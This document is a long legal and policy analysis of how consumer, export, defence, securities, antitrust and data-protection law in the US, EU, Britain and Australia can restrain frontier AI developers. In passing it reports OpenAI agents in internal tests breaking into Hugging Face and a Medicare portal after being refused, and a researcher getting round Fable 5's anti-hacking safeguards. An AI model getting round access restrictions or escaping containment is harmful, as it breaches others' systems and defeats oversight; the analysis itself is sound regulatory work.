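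LASST's first difficulty is that it was not hacked, and since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This argument has support in a 2023 case, in which California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time countering a policy that threatened its mission. OpenAI can reply that explaining AI dangers to the public is LASST's normal work.

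Intent is a bigger problem, because the borrowed statute punishes someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST relies on AB 316, California's ban on using an AI's autonomy as a defence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But removing that defence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and Hugging Face is not the plaintiff here. Bonta can avoid much of this by arguing that the testing was unfair, whether or not it broke the hacking statute. No ruling on the merits of either California suit had been reported by mid-November.

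### Whether a court order can replace a licence

Florida is asking a court to impose what amounts to a licence condition on new models. Enforcers have obtained strong restrictions on AI before. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled an FTC unfairness case by accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. Its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves.

Rite Aid's ban closely matched its violation. Most of what Florida wants, such as an end to claims that ChatGPT is safe, also closely matches the violations it alleges. The restriction on development is different because Florida's act covers trade that affects Floridians, while the restriction would govern research in California on models that nobody in Florida has bought. Even apart from the constitutional limits on stopping research, a judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents could much more easily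 order honest advertising and age checks than supervise the next training run.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. A licensing agency can publish criteria, hire engineers and revise its rules as models change, while a county judge has only the evidence that the parties choose to present. A vague order would not solve the problem. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An injunction against developing models without "independent safeguards" could fail for the same reason unless Florida specified who would test the models and what tests they had to pass.

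Enforcing the order could bring back the problem of intent. LASST wants a court to forbid unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, but California courts generally punish a party for contempt only if it wilfully disobeyed. If agents escaped again despite serious efforts to contain them, OpenAI could say that it had tried to comply. An order that required particular tests or an isolated network would be easier to enforce because a judge could check whether the company had taken those steps.

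An injunction binds only the defendant, whereas a licence would apply to every developer above a threshold. Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations, yet the order Florida seeks would leave Anthropic free to continue, and Anthropic might even benefit from not having been sued. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October could make matters worse if they obtain different orders in different states. It also matters who decides whether to restrict development. Uthmeier is asking one judge to do so soon after Florida's legislature declined to pass a bill of AI consumer protections. The Senate passed the bill in 2026, but it died in the House, whose speaker thought regulation was better left to the federal government.

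A negotiated settlement would come closer to a licence than a contested injunction would. OpenAI could accept detailed testing rules that a court might hesitate to impose, and many states could sign the same agreement. A coalition of 42 attorneys general had already subpoenaed the company in June, according to Tom's Hardware. Any outside reviewers would still need close supervision. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook required independent reviews of the company's privacy programme, and in 2017 the reviewers found the programme effective even though Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. Enforcers can also change their minds. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set aside its order against Rytr about a year after making it final.

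## Export controls, emergency powers and company law

Florida must convince a judge before it can restrict OpenAI's models, but the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's by sending a letter. Within hours of receiving it on 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The department did not have to show that either model had injured anyone, because export law protects national security and does not compensate victims. Emergency, procurement and company law can also apply to a developer that has hurt nobody. But legislators wrote these laws to protect defence supplies, investors, charities and competition, so they address dangerous models only in part.

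### Lists, licences and letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most controls are based on a list of items, often described by a technical measure such as a chip's processing power. Exporters check whether a listed item needs a licence for its destination country. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years.

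If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, US law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule matters to AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added some model weights to the list. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the rule covered only certain closed models. It set a threshold of 10^26 training operations and exempted published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally deleted the entry for weights in November 2026, according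 to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Export regulations generally exempt technology and software that is freely available to the public. They can therefore restrict a developer that keeps its weights secret, but not one that posts them online. This is backwards if the aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, although no government can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded.

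A government could require approval before publication instead, though whether the constitution allows this is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, persuaded a federal district court that export licensing violated his freedom of speech, but the case ended without a binding ruling from a higher court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would probably accept a licensing scheme for models, provided Congress passed a new law to authorise it.

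BIS can also bypass the list by privately telling a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a general rule.

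### The letter to Anthropic

The June letter was the first to restrict access to an AI model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and that Amazon's chief executive told the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, describing a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any such technique.

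According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. It therefore did not settle this technical dispute. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, it turned the models off for everyone.

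On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the remaining controls. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments. This arrangement was much like a conditional licence, but no statute set out what the conditions should be.

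The order's legal basis was weak. One provision cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on such grounds unprecedented.

Using a model remotely also probably doesn't count as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

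Commerce could respond that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* has a good reply. The regulations let a company show a foreign employee a program's object code, the version that a machine runs, without making a deemed export. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the secret source code from object code, but the regulations do not count that possibility as a release.

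*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents a better argument for Commerce. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working attack code in a model's answer might itself be technology. This would support an order to block certain answers. To justify cutting off the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

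No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. If Legion had continued, it would have had fewer arguments than usual, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which American courts normally check whether an agency gave adequate reasons. A challenger has to argue instead that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

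The letter has affected other companies without any further orders. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report that OpenAI agreed in late June to let the administration screen the users of its new model (*Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). In July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the government's voluntary testing programme (S&P Global (2026)). The Information reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed in October to use export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Joining the testing programme is hardly voluntary if a company can lose its foreign customers by refusing.

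Export control's basic flaw as a safety measure is that it depends on nationality. The June letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. A similar letter to OpenAI before the July break-in would have barred many of its foreign researchers from the tests but let their American colleagues continue. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could exclude the people needed to repair a dangerous model.

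### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The best known is the power to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Section 705 also lets the president demand reports, records and testimony needed to administer the act, even if the government does not suspect anyone of breaking the law.

President Biden used section 705 in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but President Trump revoked the order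 on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

The 2023 executive order on AI gave officials evidence from developers' records at low cost and before any harm occurred. But section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not let officials order a company to delay or repair a model, and the maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to answer is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The act also restricts publication of confidential business information, so the public and people who later sue a developer would learn little.

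Critics of the order argued that Congress meant section 705 for surveying industrial capacity, such as counting the factories that can make a part, not for supervising commercial software. No court ruled on that objection. A future president could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The government can also put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy from it. In early 2026 Anthropic would not remove two restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance of American citizens. The Defense Department then used a rarely invoked procurement law to declare Anthropic a national security risk, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. It could instead have let the contract end and bought from another supplier.

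The department made two designations under two statutes, and the courts disagreed about them. One was under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a defence system. A California federal court suspended that designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin held that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She noted that the department kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after calling it a risk. She also thought that applying the Defense Production Act to the company would imply that it was essential to national security.

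Section 4713 of title 41 is broader because it covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under that law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. It held that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

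Henderson's reading better fits the law's purpose. Congress passed the law in 2018 out of concern about hidden flaws in foreign technology, and Anthropic had hidden nothing. On the majority's reading, almost any supplier that openly limits what its software will do could count as a risk. The decision therefore gives developers that sell to the military a reason to drop safety restrictions.

The direct effect was limited to defence business. The majority's decision does not bar Anthropic from doing business with the rest of the federal government. Government lawyers also told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A developer that sells nothing to the government would face little risk from either statute.

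### Speed, secrecy and review

Officials sometimes need to act quickly. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, a rule that took a year to write would have come too late, as would a lawsuit filed after a hospital had been hacked. The objection to the June letter is that it combined speed with secrecy and almost no review. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

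Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making policy by private letter instead of applying the same public rules to everyone. In August five Democratic senators warned that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models, which the US government cannot switch off (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

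Secrecy also makes it hard to distinguish a safety measure from a punishment. Commerce did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the June letter on its merits. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Rozenshtein cites reports that it did not plan to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite, and OpenAI soon accepted limits on its own release.

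Officials could disclose much more without helping hackers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) observes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its test methods secret. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 also sets a public threshold. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that provide more than a stated amount of remote computing to Chinese companies, and it invites public comment (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). BIS did not set a comparable public threshold for access to models.

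A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the defendant, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could put a similar limit on emergency orders against AI models, so that each order lapsed unless the Commerce Department published its main reasons and a court confirmed the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process. A time limit would have forced the department to defend its evidence or back down, although it would not have spared Anthropic the first two weeks of the shutdown.

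### What a developer must tell investors

Securities law requires more disclosure, though for the benefit of investors. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances, lawsuits and main risks. If the statement is materially false or misleading, investors who bought the shares can sue, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

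Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public share offering a few weeks before the June letter, according to The Straits Times, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. When a company files confidentially, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff comment on a draft before the public sees it. The company must publish the draft at least 15 days before it begins formal presentations to investors.

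For a company of that size, the direct cost of most accidents is immaterial. If its agents did $5 million of damage, full compensation would be less than 0.001% of its value. A weakness that could lead the government to switch off its best models matters far more to investors. The June letter therefore gave Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to describe its safeguards carefully.

Companies often describe such risks in general terms, for example by warning that security might fail. Such a warning can mislead if the failure has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned in general terms about privacy failures without revealing that it had found one. Fraud rules also apply when a private company sells shares, although the SEC must usually prove intent or recklessness in such cases. In April 2025 the SEC and federal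 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping start-up, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI did work that people in the Philippines were doing by hand.

Securities law can make a company disclose facts about safety, but it gives the company little reason to dwell on its largest risks. Investors need to know about their own potential losses, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else, because shareholders lose nothing more once the developer is bankrupt.

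Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf if the directors made no real attempt to monitor a central risk or consciously ignored warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a case proceed against the board of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Model safety is at least as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. But shareholders must show bad faith, and a board that has a safety committee and receives regular reports will usually win, even if the committee makes poor decisions.

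### OpenAI's obligations as a former charity

OpenAI is subject to an unusual form of control because it began in 2015 as a non-profit. State attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, and OpenAI's stated purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. When the company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional business, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. They could have sued to stop the change.

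Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the business to reduce a risk, and can halt the release even of a model that meets the company's own standards. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

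In substance, these conditions are stronger than any yet won in a consumer-protection case. They apply before harm occurs and give a named group authority to stop a release. But the attorneys general left the technical judgment to a committee of OpenAI's foundation, and an injured outsider cannot enforce the agreement. The power to halt releases also would not have applied directly to the July tests, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. The committee would have had to use its more general power to require precautions.

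Charity regulators had no such opportunity with other developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that duty. No attorney general had to approve the corporate structure of Anthropic, Google or xAI.

### Why rivals may not be free to slow down together

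A developer can pause its own work, but it may fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. An agreement among all the leading developers would remove that fear, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Companies can face heavy fines, executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their loss.

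Good intentions are not a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defendant to argue that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed not to train larger models for six months would be making a very similar argument if they defended the agreement on safety grounds.

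There is also good reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. Companies can use a joint slowdown to avoid spending money on safety as easily as to protect the public. In AI, a slowdown could also preserve the leaders' position by discouraging smaller firms, particularly if the leaders decided which models were too dangerous to build.

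Antitrust law allows weaker forms of cooperation. Developers can usually exchange information about attacks and test methods if they don't share prices or release plans. They can write a common safety standard as long as each company stays free to decide when to release its models. Courts would judge the standard by its overall effect on competition. Developers can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the First Amendment protects joint petitions to the government even if the petitioners would profit.

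Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. Hawley rejected that idea at the September hearing and said "no" to "them colluding any further" (MeriTalk). Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a limited exemption. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, the government can invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate the distribution of protective equipment during the pandemic. Using it for an AI slowdown would be further from the section's usual purpose, which is to help industry produce more.

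## Existing regulators in Europe, Britain and Australia

American officials who wanted to restrain a developer before it hurt anyone had to use laws about exports and defence supplies. Governments in Europe, Britain and Australia have tried to use regulators that already have permanent powers over personal data and online services. These powers have worked best when a developer mishandled people's data or sold the public a risky product, and are much less useful when an AI agent breaks into a computer during an internal test.

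### Data protection in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that handle information about identifiable people in the EU, including foreign companies that offer them a service. A company needs a legal ground for using people's data, such as consent, and must tell them how it uses the data. It must normally report a data breach to its regulator within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

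A regulator can also order a company to stop using the data, which may matter more to an AI developer than a fine. Developers train chatbots on text from the web, much of it about real people, and the chatbot then processes whatever its users type. Such an order can therefore shut down the whole service.

ChatGPT suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

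The Garante took much longer to punish OpenAI, fining it €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training its models, had given people too little information, had no age checks at launch, had failed to report the March breach and had not run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. It also told OpenAI to spend six months explaining itself on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision.

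The court considered only whether Italy could punish OpenAI, not whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company answers for cross-border data processing mainly to the authority of the member state where it has its main or only European establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the March 2023 breach. The Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court held that the Garante should have sent all the files because it had not reached a final decision by February 2024.

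Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator can now pursue the allegations. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects it to take them over. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If that is right, a company could launch illegally from abroad and escape punishment by opening a European office before any regulator finished its case. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. On the Rome court's reasoning, they would all have to give up their cases once one member state recognised a DeepSeek office.

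The court relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to this opinion, a transferred case continues before the new lead authority. This supports the law firm's view that Ireland can finish the case. But the opinion isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for every member state.

The ruling leaves regulators with a faster option. As the Court of Rome noted, the GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures when another country's authority leads the case. These can last up to three months, longer than the 2023 ban did. Regulators have also changed developers' behaviour without fines. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta began training nearly a year later, after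 making it easier for people to object. In August 2024 the same regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

Formal penalties have been much rarer. The Cross-Border Data Forum observed in March 2026 that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. A negotiated change to a product helps its users, but it doesn't clarify what the law requires of other developers.

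The GDPR also does not cover many of the worst risks. A developer could train a model on lawfully obtained data, discover that the model can disable a hospital's computers, and still comply fully with data protection law. The regulator could ask where the training data came from, but not whether the model was too dangerous to run.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a wider range of risks. It regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU adopted the act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive the label, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*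 (2026).

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT did not fit that definition until OpenAI gave it web access.

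OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce what the act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists these as illegal content and harm to minors, mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. An outside auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year, and approved researchers can demand data to study these risks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission can act before anyone is hurt, unlike a family suing over a death.

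Most people who use ChatGPT are not searching the web, so it matters whether the duties cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messaging. They also see a case for covering ChatGPT's conversations, because OpenAI must assess the "related systems" behind its search service. The Commission says it can investigate such systems, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine's argument is persuasive where the same model writes both kinds of answer, because a flaw such as a tendency to encourage delusions would be present in both.

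However, the DSA's threshold is a poor guide to danger because it depends on the number of users, not on what a model can do. A developer with a more capable hacking model but only ten million European users would avoid the strictest duties. A model deployed internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in, would also avoid them because it has no public users.

### Britain's sector regulators

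In 2023, Britain's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields, rather than create an AI regulator or pass an AI statute. It wanted to be flexible and agile and to encourage innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in September 2026 Britain still relied on existing regulators.

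At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. Dividing responsibility this way makes sense when the harm comes from how a business uses a model. If a bank rejects loan applicants because of their race, the Equality Act applies to the bank whether a person or a model made the decision. But nobody has the job of checking the model before the bank buys it.

The Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to regulating chatbots themselves. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it against search services, pornography sites and services that let users share content with one another. As passed, the act covers a chatbot that searches many websites, or one that lets users share its output or the characters they create. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user, without searching the web, is generally outside the act unless it produces pornography. The act could therefore cover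 encouragement to self-harm on a forum but not the same encouragement in a private chat with a chatbot. In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

When the act does apply, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the service in Britain, even if the company has no office there. But the act's duties concern what a service shows its users, so extending them to every chatbot would still not cover an agent that attacks another company during a test.

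British regulators mainly want more money. Three of them told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the legal framework for tackling AI discrimination was largely in place. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, the equivalent of a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

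The committee, which has members from both houses of Parliament, nevertheless concluded on 14 September that the law was not fit for purpose. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, explains that British law applies mainly once somebody deploys an AI system, so responsibility falls on the system's users, not its designers. Regulators cannot test a model before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous.

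These views can be reconciled. The regulators were discussing harms within their own fields, where a bigger budget would help. The committee was also concerned with developers' earlier decisions, which fall outside every regulator's field. More money for the Equality and Human Rights Commission would not let it inspect an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to test such models, but it has no statutory powers and so depends on developers' cooperation.

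The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill and a single independent regulator that could set codes of practice, demand information and punish companies. The regulator could also test systems before release and withdraw dangerous ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Developers would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights when designing a system as well as when selling it. The committee also proposed banning some uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) reports that the proposed bans also cover developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with the details left to a public consultation.

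Ludlam and colleagues object that a single regulator might not understand how hospitals, law firms and other industries use AI. The regulators who gave evidence in February made a similar point and preferred a coordinating body. This is a good reason to let health regulators oversee how hospitals use AI, but a weaker reason not to supervise frontier developers centrally, because testing whether a model can escape its containment takes the same skills whichever industry later buys it. Parliament could give the AI Security Institute legal powers over developers and let existing regulators oversee how their industries use AI.

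Ludlam and colleagues also point out that AI products keep changing after release, so a single test before launch would soon be out of date. A regulator would need to test major updates too, which would cost more. The government was due to reply to the committee by 14 November 2026, but the committee cannot force it to legislate.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia considered a new law but decided against it. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection. Most of these laws are technology-neutral, meaning they apply to a company whether or not it uses AI. Six months after the plan, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

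On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal test visited a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It first looked up figures in the ordinary way, but when the site refused some of its requests, it got round the restrictions. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it had decided to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached non-public files and apparently wrote files to an internal server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

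The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained mostly about how long OpenAI took to tell the government.

OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 30 days later and 84 days after the break-in. It sent the notice to a public mailbox for reporting security weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate,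 the government's cyber-security agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later cited emails and texts that showed delays within the government too.

OpenAI's delay probably did not break any Australian deadline. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report a serious breach of personal information that it holds. Services Australia, not OpenAI, held these files, and they apparently contained no personal information. Government systems had not detected the intrusion, so officials might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not told them.

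Albanese announced a forensic investigation and a taskforce on 24 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law was "fit for purpose", and the government would decide whether to involve the police. The minister for government services also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. Moving the data would make another break-in harder but would not change OpenAI's obligations.

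Australia's Criminal Code also requires intent. It punishes a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend".

An unusual rule in Australian law could help the prosecution. A court can treat a company as having intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required obedience to the law. A prosecutor could therefore rely on how OpenAI supervised its agents, without finding an employee who wanted to hack Medicare. The case would still be difficult, because the prosecutor would have to connect the access to something an employee did, such as starting the test. The Hugging Face attack came three weeks later, so it could not show what OpenAI knew in June. Prosecutors have seldom used the rule,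 so it is hard to predict what a court would require.

### How the three compare

Italy's temporary ban was the fastest of these interventions, ten days after ChatGPT's data breach. The Garante took more than 19 months to fine OpenAI and then lost on appeal. The Commission designated ChatGPT nearly four years after its launch, and three years after Vermeulen and Lemoine had explored ways to do so. Australia set up its taskforce within two weeks of OpenAI's email, but the break-in was already three months old.

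Britain's AI Security Institute has the clearest technical expertise but cannot require developers to let it test their models. The European Commission can compel OpenAI to hand over information about ChatGPT and pay for an annual audit, though auditors used to social networks may know little about testing a model's ability to hack. Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, but its role is to advise rather than license models.

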